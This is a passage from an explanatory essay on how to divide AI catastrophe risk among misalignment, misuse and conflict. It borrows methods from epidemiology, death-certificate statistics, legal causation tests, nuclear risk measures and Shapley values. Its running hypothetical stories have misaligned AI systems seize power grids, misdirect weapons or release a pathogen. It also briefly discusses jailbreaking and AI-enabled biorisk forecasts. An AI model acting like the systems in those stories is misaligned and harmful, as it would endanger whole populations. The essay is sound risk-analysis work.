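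| Add back the cases with all three routes | 8 + 2 | 10 |

The overlap for each pair includes the 2 points with all three routes. The first step counts those points three times and the second removes them three times, so the last step has to add them back once.

This method gives the right answer, but it needs four figures that forecasters rarely have reason to publish, one for each pair of routes and one for all three. A reader who has only the individual figures of 7%, 6% and 5% can narrow the total to between 7%, if misalignment contributed to every catastrophe, and 18%, if no catastrophe was jointly caused.

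### When every specialist leaves out the mixed cases

The opposite mistake starts with a *sole-cause count*, which includes only the cases in which a route acted alone. In the running example, the sole-cause counts are 2% for misalignment, 1% for misuse and 1% for conflict. Their 4% total leaves out all 6 percentage points of joint catastrophe.

A group of forecasters can unintentionally ignore most of the risk by dividing up the work. Suppose a government asks an alignment researcher, a counter-terrorism analyst and a specialist in nuclear war for one probability each. The alignment researcher leaves out story (a) because a criminal gang set the system loose. The analyst also leaves it out, because she models only attackers who control their tools, and the gang had lost control before most of the harm. Each reasonably believes that the case belongs to the other, so it is missing from the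 total when the government adds up their answers.

Specialists usually have good reasons for limiting their scope. Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the safeguards against malicious people differ greatly from those against malicious AI systems, and a developer might sensibly give the two jobs to different teams. Jackson and colleagues cover only catastrophic misuse (through cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and some kinds of loss of control. They state these limits openly and do not offer a total. But somebody who later combines several such studies may wrongly assume that together they cover everything.

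Specialists may also follow different conventions. If the alignment researcher counts every case that involves misalignment while the other two count only pure cases, the sum is 7 + 1 + 1 = 9. If the analyst also includes mixed cases, it is 7 + 6 + 1 = 14. The eight possible combinations of the two conventions give sums from 4 to 18, and none equals the true total of 10. A sum close to 10, such as 9, would only mean that the omissions and the double counting had nearly cancelled out.

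Asking every specialist for both counts would considerably narrow the range for the total probability. For each route, the any-mention count minus the sole-cause count gives the joint part: 5 points for misalignment, 5 for misuse and 4 for conflict, or 14 in all. If every joint catastrophe involved exactly two routes, each would be counted twice, so the joint catastrophes would have a combined probability of 7 points. At the other extreme, all 4 of the joint points for conflict could involve all three routes, leaving 1 point shared by misalignment and misuse, for a combined probability of 5 points. Adding the 4 points for single routes puts the total between 9% and 11%. With the any-mention counts alone, it could be anywhere between 7% and 18%.

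### Certificates that listed only COVID-19

In 2020, many Americans mistook the number of death certificates that listed only COVID-19 for the true number of deaths from the disease. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Weekly Updates by Select Demographic and Geographic Characteristics* (2020) reported that 6% of the death certificates mentioning COVID-19 gave no other cause, and included a table of the other conditions listed on the rest.

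In late August a social media account claimed that only 6% of the 153,504 recorded deaths, or 9,210, were really from COVID-19. President Donald Trump shared the post on 30 August. *CDC Did Not ‘Admit Only 6%’ of Recorded Deaths from COVID-19*, a FactCheck.org article, quotes a CDC spokesman saying that COVID-19 was the underlying cause in 92% of the deaths that mentioned it. The share of these deaths attributed to COVID-19 could therefore be 100%, 92% or 6%, depending on whether one counted every death certificate that mentioned it, those that listed it as the underlying cause, or those that listed it as the only cause.

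The sole-cause count was also small for 2020 as a whole. Gundlapalli, Lavery and colleagues (2021), in *Death Certificate–Based ICD-10 Diagnosis Codes for COVID-19 Mortality Surveillance*, examined 378,048 certificates from that year that listed COVID-19. Of these, 20,915 (5.5%) listed nothing else. Of the rest, 97% included a condition that COVID-19 could plausibly have caused, such as pneumonia, or one that could plausibly have contributed to the death, such as diabetes.

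COVID-19 can kill by causing pneumonia or respiratory failure. A doctor who recorded these conditions was correctly describing the chain of events, but the death was then left out of the sole-cause count. Gundlapalli and colleagues think the certificates that listed only COVID-19 are the ones that need better documentation, because the researchers could not use these to assess whether the disease had caused the death. Such certificates were more common for people who died at home (8.6%) or were dead on arrival at hospital (10%). The posts had therefore treated only the deaths with the least supporting detail as genuine. The study is limited because the researchers could not compare the certificates with medical records or autopsies.

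Readers could also misread the agency's table in the other direction, by adding up its figures for the separate conditions. The sum is about 493,000, nearly three times the 174,470 COVID-19 deaths the table covered, and the agency included a note telling readers not to add them.

An AI catastrophe can be misread in the same way. In the running example, a critic of safety rules could say that misuse "really" accounts for only 1 of the 10 points, because a war or a misaligned system also played a part in the other 5 points that involve misuse. That would be the correct sole-cause count, but it would badly mislead readers about what misusers had done. We can't tell from either the 1 or the any-mention figure of 6 how many of these catastrophes would still happen if nobody misused AI, since that depends on whether the other routes would have been enough.

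## Asking what would have happened without each route

A forecaster who wants to know how much of the risk would remain without a route has to imagine the same period with that route gone. Lawyers in England and the United States usually begin an inquiry into causation in this way, using the *but-for test* to ask whether the harm would have happened without a given cause. If the forecaster applies the test to every catastrophe in her table, she gets each route's *avertable share*, the part of the total probability that would disappear without that route.

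She first has to decide what the world without a route looks like. Removing misuse from story (a) means more than removing one gang. If a second gang would have stolen the same system a month later, the first gang's theft was not necessary for the blackout, but misuse was. Misalignment is harder to remove, because the natural replacement is an equally capable system that does what its users want, and in stories (a) and (d) the users want to do harm.

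| Story | Points | Without misalignment | Without misuse | Without conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 2 | The gang collects a ransom and restores the power | Nobody lets the system into the grids | Not involved |
| (b) | 1 | The weapons fire only on the enemy | Not involved | Nobody hands over the weapons |
| (c) | 1 | Not involved | Nobody attacks the warning network | The government has no rival to blame |
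| (d) | 2 | The disease starts among enemy civilians and may spread anyway | Nobody releases the disease | The faction has no enemy to attack |

On this reading, every contributing route was necessary in the first three stories. Story (d) is less certain, because diseases can cross borders without help. If the original outbreak would have killed a tenth of humanity by itself, removing misalignment would avert nothing in that story, and misalignment's avertable share would fall from 7 points to 5. Story (a) has a similar weakness, since an obedient system would also keep the grids down if the governments refused to pay.

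The threshold for a catastrophe also affects the answer. Suppose the disease in story (d) kills 12% of humanity with the misaligned system's help and would have killed 8% without it. Removing the misalignment would then avert a catastrophe as defined here, although two thirds as many people would still die.

### Necessary together or sufficient alone

If every route in a joint catastrophe was necessary, removing misalignment averts 7 points, misuse 6 and conflict 5, as in the any-mention count. The opposite extreme is *overdetermination*, in which each route was enough by itself to cause the catastrophe. Removing one route then prevents none of the joint catastrophes, so the avertable shares are 2, 1 and 1, as in the sole-cause count. In this case, no route passes the but-for test for the six joint points, even though those disasters had causes.

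| How the routes combine in joint cases | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each was necessary | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| Each was sufficient | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Necessary in (a) and (b), sufficient in (c) and (d) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |

Joint necessity therefore pushes the sum of the shares above the total probability, and overdetermination pushes it below. As with any-mention counts, the sum is the total probability times a mean. Here that is the mean number of individually necessary routes, which is 1.8 in the first row, 0.4 in the second and 1 in the third. The shares in the third row add up to 10 only because the two effects cancel out.

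Epidemiologists face the same ambiguity when they have figures only for whole populations. In *On causal and preventive interdependence*, Pearce and Greenland (2023) imagine two people exposed to two hazards. Either hazard alone would make the first person ill, but the second becomes ill only if exposed to both. Removing either hazard would prevent only the second person's illness, so each hazard appears to account for half the cases. The figures would be the same if one hazard had harmed only the first person and the other only the second. To tell these situations apart, a researcher needs to know how the hazards work.

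### Component causes and attributable fractions

In 1976, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that helps show the difference between necessity and sufficiency. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces the disease. Each member is a *component cause*. Epidemiologists often draw the set as a pie with one slice for each component, and removing any slice stops that pie from producing the disease.

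In one of their examples, a head injury permanently damages a person's balance. Many years later the person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice acted together to cause the break, even though years separated them. Both are slices of the same pie, perhaps along with the person's shoes and the lack of a handrail.

In story (a), the pie would include the theft, the system's unintended aims and power grids that an intruder could control remotely. Two routes are both necessary when they are slices of the same pie and no other pie is complete. A case is overdetermined when two pies are complete and each contains a different route.

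Epidemiologists measure what removing a cause would achieve with the *attributable fraction*. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, gives the formula:

**attributable fraction = [P(D) − P(D | not exposed)] ÷ P(D)**

P(D) is the probability of disease in the whole population over some period, and P(D | not exposed) is the probability among people not exposed to the suspected cause. If all the routes in each joint catastrophe were necessary, the corresponding fraction for misalignment is (10 − 3) ÷ 10, or 70%. The fractions for misuse and conflict are 60% and 50%, for a total of 180%. If each route were sufficient, the three fractions are 20%, 10% and 10%.

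The formula has a causal meaning only if the unexposed people show what would have happened to the exposed people without the exposure. A forecaster has no comparable world without misaligned systems, so she has to estimate the effect of an intervention directly. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the fraction in terms of an intervention. Its second term is the probability of disease if somebody set the risk factor to a baseline value.

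Pearce and Greenland show why a sum can exceed 100%, using invented figures for lung cancer among smokers who work with asbestos. They assume for this example that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that no case is overdetermined.

| What the case required | Cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1 |
| Asbestos but not smoking | 4 |
| Smoking but not asbestos | 9 |
| Both | 21 |
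| Total | 35 |

Removing smoking would avert 30 of the 35 cases (86%), and removing asbestos would avert 25 (71%, misprinted in the manuscript as 61%). The percentages add up to 157% because the 21 cases that required both exposures are counted in each. Removing both exposures would avert only 34 cases.

People who assume such fractions can't add up to more than 100% can draw bad conclusions from them. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that workplace exposures accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, because one case can have several causes and the sum "has no upper limit". The 40% may still have been too high, but showing that required other evidence. Adding up the percentages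 for other routes would likewise fail to rebut a figure of 70% for misalignment.

Epidemiologists disagree about whether attributable fractions from a single statistical model can add up to more than 100%, as Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes. Rowe, Powell and Flanders, who wrote the 2004 paper *Why population attributable fractions can sum to more than one*, are among those who accept such sums. They seem right if the fraction is meant to show what removing one cause would achieve. Dividing up the cases, for example to share out a bill, requires a different measure.

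A broad definition can also produce a high fraction. Levine points out that a researcher could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 years old without learning anything about its causes. Defining misalignment as a catch-all would inflate its avertable share in the same way.

### Catastrophes caused and catastrophes averted

A route can cause a catastrophe that would have happened anyway, a little later. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, call a case *etiologic* if the exposure helped to cause it, and *excess* if it would not have occurred by the end of the study without the exposure. The attributable fraction as usually defined counts only excess cases, which are a subset of the etiologic ones, so it can be much smaller than the share of cases the exposure helped to cause.

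In one hypothetical example, soldiers are exposed to radiation in a nuclear weapons test. Over the next 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, and 18 would have done so without the test. The excess fraction is therefore 6 ÷ 24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused mutations in six men and had no effect on the rest, in which case it caused 25% of the cases. Or it may have brought every case forward by five years, so that six men fell ill in the last five years of the study instead of after it ended. The radiation would then have helped to cause all 24 cases, although the other 18 men would still have had leukaemia by year 20 without it. Even with a perfect comparison group, researchers could not tell which explanation was true, and a larger study would not help.

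Over a long enough period, the gap can be as wide as possible. Before modern life support, overt rabies killed everyone who developed it, as far as is known. Yet Greenland and Robins note that its excess fraction after 120 years is zero, because all the victims would have died by then even without rabies.

AI forecasts have this problem because they cover a fixed period. Suppose that in story (a) a careless company would have connected the misaligned system to a power grid eight years after the theft. Removing misuse then averts the blackout in a five-year forecast but only delays it in a twenty-year forecast. If every route was otherwise necessary, the avertable share of misuse is 6 points in the shorter forecast and 4 in the longer one, although the gang would still have caused the earlier blackout. Two forecasters who agree about every event can therefore disagree about the avertable share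 just because their forecasts end in different years.

Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, illustrate the same problem with an invented study of liver cancer. They compare 100 people who have a gene variant with 100 people who lack it but are otherwise identical. After 12 years, five people with the variant have cancer, against three without it, so the variant appears to have caused two cases. It actually caused three, but one of those people would have developed cancer later in the study anyway, from hepatitis C and alcohol.

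They also show that such backup causes are more common when two mechanisms share a component. Suppose one pie needs condition A in addition to the exposure, another needs B and C, and each condition occurs independently in 40% of people. The share of exposed people who complete both pies is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If the second pie needs A and B instead, the share rises to 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

AI routes probably share several components, such as widely available powerful models and badly protected infrastructure. If a terrorist could use AI to shut down a continent's power supply, a misaligned system could do it too. This is a reason to expect some overdetermination, especially in long forecasts, and to doubt avertable shares that are set equal to the any-mention count.

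### Repairing the test for overdetermined cases

Suppose terrorists and a misaligned AI system release two different pathogens on the same day. Each pathogen alone would have killed a tenth of humanity by the same date, and neither release influenced the other. Under the but-for test, neither release counts as a cause of the catastrophe, because the other would have been enough to produce it.

Lawyers have a repair called the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal scholar Richard Wright developed and named it in the 1980s, building on work by Hart and Honoré. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary member of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The investigator can apply it to the terrorists in three steps:

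1. She lists actual conditions that were together enough for the catastrophe, leaving out the AI system's release. The list might be the terrorists' release, a population without immunity and the lack of a vaccine.
2. She removes the terrorists' release from the list.
3. She checks whether the remaining conditions are still sufficient. They are not, so the terrorists' release was a cause.

Repeating the same steps for the other pathogen shows that the system's release was also a cause, so the catastrophe counts under both misuse and misalignment, as it would in an any-mention count.

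The investigator has to choose the set carefully when one cause acts before another. In an example from Greenland and Robins, a machine gun kills a soldier at the Somme ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. Only the bullet passes the test. The explosion does not belong to a set that was sufficient for his death, because that set would also have to include his being alive when the shell exploded, and he was already dead. Likewise, an AI system that released its pathogen after the terrorists' epidemic had killed a tenth of humanity would not have caused the catastrophe.

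The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reached a similar result with a formal model. They represent each event as a variable and write an equation for how it depends on the others. In the two-pathogen case, let T be 1 if the terrorists release their pathogen, M be 1 if the misaligned system releases its own, and C be 1 if there is a catastrophe. The equation is C = T or M, and all three variables are 1.

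In their 2005 definition, T = 1 is an actual cause of C = 1 if it meets three conditions. First, T and C must both actually be 1. Second, there must be some setting of the other variables under which changing T changes C, and restoring T must bring C back whether or not those other variables return to their actual values. Third, the proposed cause must contain nothing superfluous. To test the second condition, the investigator sets M to 0. The catastrophe then happens if T = 1 but not if T = 0, and with T = 1 it still happens when M returns to 1. The terrorists' release therefore qualifies as a cause, and by symmetry so does the system's release.

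Halpern published a simpler version in 2015, in which the investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. M then has to stay at 1, and changing T alone makes no difference. Changing both does, so the pair is the cause and each release is only part of it. If the catastrophe had required both pathogens, each release would be a separate cause. This version may be more useful to a forecaster because its result depends on whether the routes were jointly necessary or overdetermined. The NESS test gives the same answer in both situations.

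The results of these formal definitions also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If she models the soldier's death with the equation "bullet or shell", the bullet and the shell have the same role, and both are causes under the 2005 definition. To get the right answer, she has to add a variable for whether he was still alive when the shell exploded.

Both repairs identify causes, which matters for blame and for understanding what happened, but they don't change what prevention would achieve. Stopping only the terrorists would have saved nobody, even though their release was one of the catastrophe's causes.

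### When a route only raises the probability

Often nobody can say whether a disaster would have happened without a given route, only that the route made it more likely. Suppose war raises the probability of a disaster like story (b) from 0.25% to 1%, because generals at war are more willing to let an unreliable system control weapons. Removing conflict would then cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points, or 75%. If such a disaster happened during a war, 75% would be the best estimate of the chance that peace would have prevented it. The chance that war helped to cause it may differ, since war might also have brought forward a handover of control that would have happened anyway.

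Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) give real forecasts that allow a calculation of this kind in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. For the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was to kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
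|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

If we take the baseline as the risk without the first capability, the excess fraction is (1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 1.5, or 80%. So if AI did match the virologists, about four in five of these epidemics would not have happened without that ability.

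However, the baseline is an unconditional forecast, not one for a world without the capability, so it already includes some chance that AI would match the virologists. If an expert put that chance at 10%, the worlds where AI matched them would contribute 0.15 of a percentage point to her 0.3%. The other 0.15 would come from the remaining 90% of worlds, where the risk would be about 0.17%, and the excess fraction would rise to 89%. This correction is rough because the figures are group medians, which need not be consistent with each other as one person's probabilities should be.

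The 80% figure may also be too high. An expert who hears that AI has matched the virologists may infer that AI has improved in other ways that help an attacker. Her 1.5% would then reflect all of that progress, and removing the one ability would reduce the risk by less than the calculation suggests.

In the influenza forecasts, the avertable shares add up to more than 100%. Without the capability, the risk falls from 1.25% to 0.3%, a reduction of 76%. With the capability but also the safeguards, it falls to 0.4%, a reduction of 68%. The reductions total 144% because many of the epidemics need both a capable AI and an absence of safeguards, so they count towards both. The safeguards were measures against *jailbreaking* (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a legal duty for sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Experts forecast only their combined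 effect, so the figures don't show how much either would achieve alone.

One of the conditions soon came true. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the test in April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. A model can do well on a test of laboratory problems without enabling somebody to do the work, so the result doesn't show that the risk is now 1.5% a year.

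Later forecasts support that caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports on a mid-2025 randomised trial of language models as an aid to laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, the probability of an outbreak would double. A doubling implies an excess fraction of 50%, well below the 80% from the earlier survey. All these forecasts concern disasters thousands of times smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, so they are a poor guide to the share of catastrophes that AI misuse would cause.

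### How nuclear engineers rank causes

Engineers who assess the risk of nuclear accidents rank causes without trying to make their contributions add up to 100%. They begin by listing *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the accident. A cut set is much like one of Rothman's pies.

Suppose a reactor overheats if two pumps both fail or if one pipe breaks. Each pump independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, so the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The pipe also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. The total risk is 2 in 10,000, ignoring the tiny chance that both pumps fail and the pipe also breaks.

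The *Fussell–Vesely importance* of a component is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing it. In this example it is 50% for each pump and 50% for the pipe, which adds up to 150%. *Risk reduction worth* is the total risk divided by the risk that would remain if the component never failed. It is 2 for all three components, because making any one of them perfect would halve the risk. Engineers can use either measure to decide which part to improve first, and they have no reason to add the figures.

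When cut sets rarely occur together, as in a well-designed reactor, the two measures contain the same information:

Fussell–Vesely importance ≈ 1 − (1 ÷ risk reduction worth)

The approximation fails when overdetermination is common, as it may be for AI catastrophes.

| Route | Fussell–Vesely importance, either version | Risk reduction worth if each route was necessary | Risk reduction worth if each was sufficient |
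|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 70% | 3.33 | 1.25 |
| Misuse | 60% | 2.5 | 1.11 |
| Conflict | 50% | 2 | 1.11 |

Here, Fussell–Vesely importance means the chance that at least one cut set containing the route occurred, given a catastrophe. This equals the any-mention share and doesn't depend on how the routes combine. Some engineers instead define it as the proportional fall in risk if a component never failed, which would make it 20%, 10% and 10% in the version where each route was sufficient. A forecaster who uses the term should also give the formula. Risk reduction worth is less ambiguous and measures the but-for effect directly.

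A third measure, *risk achievement worth*, is how many times higher the risk would be if a component had certainly failed. If one pump is already broken, only the other can keep the reactor from overheating, and the risk is about 50 times as high. A similar figure for AI would help a government decide which existing protections are most important to keep. For example, good security around the most capable models might keep the present risk of misuse low, which would make the avertable share of misuse small. That would be a poor reason to cut spending on security.

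### What a prevention budget needs to know

A government deciding which programmes to fund needs to know how much each would reduce the total probability of catastrophe, given everything else it is doing. If a programme against one route has no effect on the other routes, that route's avertable share is only an upper limit on what the programme could achieve.

Suppose that each route in the joint cases was necessary, and that two programmes cost the same. One would prevent half of all misuse and so avert about 3 points, while the other would prevent a tenth of all misalignment and avert 0.7 points. The government should fund the first, even though misalignment has the larger avertable share.

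Levine makes a similar objection to ranking health risks by their attributable fractions. She argues that the number of obesity deaths a government could prevent depends on how it reduces obesity. Persuading people to change their diet and exercise would affect their health very differently from widespread liposuction. "Removing misuse" is just as vague as "reducing obesity". A developer might vet its users, refuse dangerous requests or keep its best models secret, and each choice would prevent different disasters.

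Removing one route can also leave more room for another, as in the trade-off between alignment and misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

The effect of a programme also depends on which others are already in place. The table shows what happens if a government removes misalignment first, then misuse, then conflict.

| Route removed | Points averted if each route was necessary | Points averted if each was sufficient |
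|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, first | 7 | 2 |
| Misuse, second | 2 | 3 |
| Conflict, third | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

If programmes close the routes one after another and every route was necessary for the catastrophe, the first programme achieves most of the reduction in risk, and the figures match those of a priority rule that ranks the routes in the same order. If each route was sufficient by itself, the last programme appears to achieve the most, because the earlier ones have already closed the other routes that could have caused the catastrophe.

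This can mislead a government that evaluates programmes separately. Suppose each route would cost $3 billion to remove and the government is willing to pay $1 billion for each point averted. If each route was sufficient, removing only misalignment would avert 2 points, and removing only misuse or only conflict would avert 1 point. The government would therefore reject all three programmes, even though together they would avert 10 points for $9 billion.

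For some purposes, the important effect is delay. Greenland and Robins suggest measuring years of life lost when the timing of a disease matters as much as whether it occurs. If a programme against misuse would postpone the blackout in story (a) by eight years, a twenty-year forecast would show no benefit from the programme in that story. But many people would live eight years longer, and engineers might use the time to make the system safe or protect the grids.

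## Splitting one catastrophe into fractional shares

Avertable shares need not add up to the total probability, which makes them awkward for dividing a fixed sum, such as a compensation bill. If a forecaster splits each joint catastrophe into fractions, the figures add up and she doesn't have to choose a single cause. She might count a disaster with two routes as half a case of each, but she has to decide how large the fractions should be.

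### Three ways to weight a death certificate

In *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016) tried three weighting formulas on French death certificates. Under each formula, the weights on a certificate add up to 1, so every death still counts once. In the table, n is the number of conditions on the certificate, m is the number in Part 2, and w is the weight the researcher chooses for the underlying cause.

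| Formula | Underlying cause | Each other condition in Part 1 | Each condition in Part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 ÷ n | 1 ÷ n | 1 ÷ n |
| Extra weight for the underlying cause | w | (1 − w) ÷ (n − 1) | (1 − w) ÷ (n − 1) |
| Part 2 only | w | 0 | (1 − w) ÷ m |

If the underlying cause is the only condition on the certificate, it gets the full weight. Like the weighted count of Australian deaths described earlier, the Part 2 formula leaves out the consequences of the underlying cause.

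In the researchers' example, a patient dies of pneumonia, due to chronic respiratory failure, due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways). Part 2 lists diabetes and dementia. With w set at 0.5, the weights are:

| Condition | Official method | Equal shares | Extra weight | Part 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Chronic respiratory failure | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0 |
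| COPD (underlying cause) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Dementia | 0 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Equal shares give the pneumonia the same weight as the lung disease that led to it. They also assign 60% of the death to the lung disease and its two complications together, so a doctor who lists more steps in a chain leaves a smaller share for diabetes and dementia.

### What the weights did to French death rates

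Piffaretti and colleagues applied the formulas to all 552,571 deaths in France in 2010. The death certificates listed 3.4 causes on average. The table shows how much some death rates, adjusted for age and sex, differed from the rates based on the underlying cause alone.

| Cause | Equal shares | Extra weight (w = 0.5) | Part 2 only (w = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | −36% | −26% | −7% |
| Injuries and other external causes | −40% | −31% | −13% |
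| Infectious diseases | +22% | +16% | −14% |
| Diabetes | −25% | −9% | +30% |
| Mental disorders | +2% | 0% | +34% |
| Skin diseases | +69% | +44% | +42% |
| Ill-defined causes | +253% | +194% | +15% |

Every formula reduces the weight given to tumours, because coders usually select a tumour as the underlying cause when a death certificate mentions one. The reduction is much smaller under the Part 2 formula, which gives no weight to a cancer's complications.

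For diabetes and infectious diseases, even whether their share of deaths rises or falls depends on the formula. Infections are often complications of other conditions, which probably explains why their share rises when the formula counts complications and falls when it doesn't. A health ministry could use the same death certificates to report that official tables overstate or understate deaths from diabetes.

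The researchers prefer the Part 2 formula because it is the easiest to interpret. But it works only if doctors put each condition in the correct part of the certificate, and they often make mistakes. It also suits studies of a disease better than studies of its complications.

Piffaretti and colleagues admit that their value for w is subjective, but point out that so is setting it to 1, as official statistics in effect do. They chose 0.5 to show clearly what weighting does, and they recommend trying other values. They also suggest that countries might one day agree on a set of weights. Agreement would make national figures comparable, but it would not show that half of a death should be assigned to the underlying cause.

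### Fractional shares in the running example

With equal shares, misalignment keeps the 2 points in which it acts alone. It also gets half of the 2 points in story (a), half of the 1 point in story (b) and a third of the 2 points in story (d), for a total of 4.17. The table also shows the result if the forecaster gives the first event a fixed weight and divides the rest equally among the other routes, dating each route from its first act.

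| Weighting of joint cases | Misalignment | Misuse | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.17 | 3.17 | 2.67 |
| Half to the first event | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Three quarters to the first event | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Everything to the first event | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Each row adds up to 10, apart from rounding. If the first event gets a weight of exactly two thirds, all three routes get 3.33 points. Misalignment ranks first at any lower weight and last at any higher one. The forecaster's choice of weight therefore decides the ranking, and she cannot tell from the stories whether 0.6 or 0.7 is right.

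The Part 2 formula gives the same result as the first-event rule (misalignment 2, misuse 4 and conflict 4) because each joint story is a single chain, with no other route in Part 2. But an investigator might reasonably treat misalignment as an existing defect and list it in Part 2. With half the weight on the first event, the figures become misalignment 4.5, misuse 3 and conflict 2.5. This change is smaller than under an exclusive rule that dates misalignment from training.

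Equal shares also depend on how finely the forecaster divides the routes. Suppose she again splits conflict into open war and hostile rivalry, and both contribute to all 5 points that involve conflict. Their combined share is 3.33 points, compared with 2.67 when conflict is a single route, and the other two routes lose a third of a point each.

Misalignment's share of 4.17 points is the probability that a catastrophe happens and that a random choice among its contributing routes selects misalignment. Few people would want to know this for its own sake, and the share is easy to misread. It can be mistaken for the probability that misalignment will contribute to a catastrophe, which is 7%, or for the amount by which removing misalignment would reduce the probability of catastrophe.

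### Weights taken from the data

Dobson, McElwee and colleagues (2023), in *A new data driven method for summarising multiple cause of death data*, tried to avoid choosing w. Their method gives a contributing cause more weight if it often accompanies the underlying cause in question. For each pair of causes, they calculate:

x = deaths with underlying cause u and contributing cause c ÷ all deaths with underlying cause u

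On a certificate with n contributing causes, c's share of the death is x ÷ n, and the underlying cause's share is the remainder. Suppose diabetes appears on a fifth of the certificates that have heart disease as the underlying cause, so x is 0.2. If one of those certificates lists diabetes and one other contributing cause, diabetes's share is 0.2 ÷ 2, or a tenth of the death. Like the Part 2 formula, this method ignores conditions that the underlying cause led to.

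The researchers applied it to 1,663,234 deaths of Australians aged 60 or over between 2006 and 2018. Compared with the official method, the share of deaths attributed to hypertensive disease rose from 1.13% to 2.05%, while ischaemic heart disease fell from 14.98% to 14.37% and stroke and related diseases fell from 8.13% to 7.50%. The shares for cancers barely changed, with lung cancer, for example, falling from 5.46% to 5.22%. The order of the leading causes also changed little within each age and sex group, which the researchers take as support for the official method. They propose publishing the new figures alongside the official ones.

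The researchers argue that fixed weights reduce cancer's share too much, since a 50% weight on the underlying cause cut lung cancer's share to 2.96% in their comparison. That comparison may overstate the effect, because a death with no contributing cause should keep its full weight, and they say that cancers usually have few contributing causes or none. In France, Piffaretti and colleagues found that a very similar formula reduced the lung cancer rate by only 10%.

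A more serious weakness is that two conditions can often occur together without one contributing much to deaths from the other. In the same paper's invented set of ten deaths, only one death has cause C as its underlying cause, and its certificate also lists cause A. Since A appears on 100% of the certificates with that underlying cause, A gets the whole death and C gets nothing. Such extreme results are rare in large national datasets, but three AI routes that often occur together could come close to them.

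Strictly applied, the method would assign every joint story in the running example to its first event, because the later routes are consequences of it. If the forecaster counts the later routes anyway, she gets 4.5 points for misalignment, 3.25 for misuse and 2.25 for conflict. Misalignment contributes to 3 of the 4 points that start with conflict, so it receives three quarters of story (b), although nothing in that story makes misalignment three times as important as the war. The "data" here are also only the forecaster's own probabilities.

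### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is economists' standard way to divide the result of joint action. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The players here are the routes, and a coalition is any set of them. Each route's share is the difference it makes when it joins, averaged over all the orders in which the routes could join one at a time.

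Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the idea to people who have jointly caused damage. They write v(S) for the damage that would have happened if only the people in set S had acted wrongly. For a catastrophe with three routes, let v be 1 if a set of routes would have produced it and 0 if not, and write M for misalignment, U for misuse and C for conflict. Misalignment's share is then:

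⅓ v(M) + ⅙ [v(MU) − v(U)] + ⅙ [v(MC) − v(C)] + ⅓ [v(MUC) − v(UC)]

Ferey and Dehez point out that only the last bracket corresponds to the but-for test, since it compares what happened with the same events minus misalignment. The other terms measure what misalignment adds when one or both of the other routes are absent, so someone can have a positive share of the damage without having been necessary for it.

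If all three routes were necessary, v is 1 only for the full set, so the last bracket is 1, the others are 0, and misalignment gets a third. If each route was sufficient on its own, v(M) is 1 and all the brackets are 0, so misalignment again gets a third. In the first case the last route to arrive completes the catastrophe, and in the second the first route to arrive is enough to cause it. The share is a third in both cases because all three routes have the same chance of arriving first and the same chance of arriving last.

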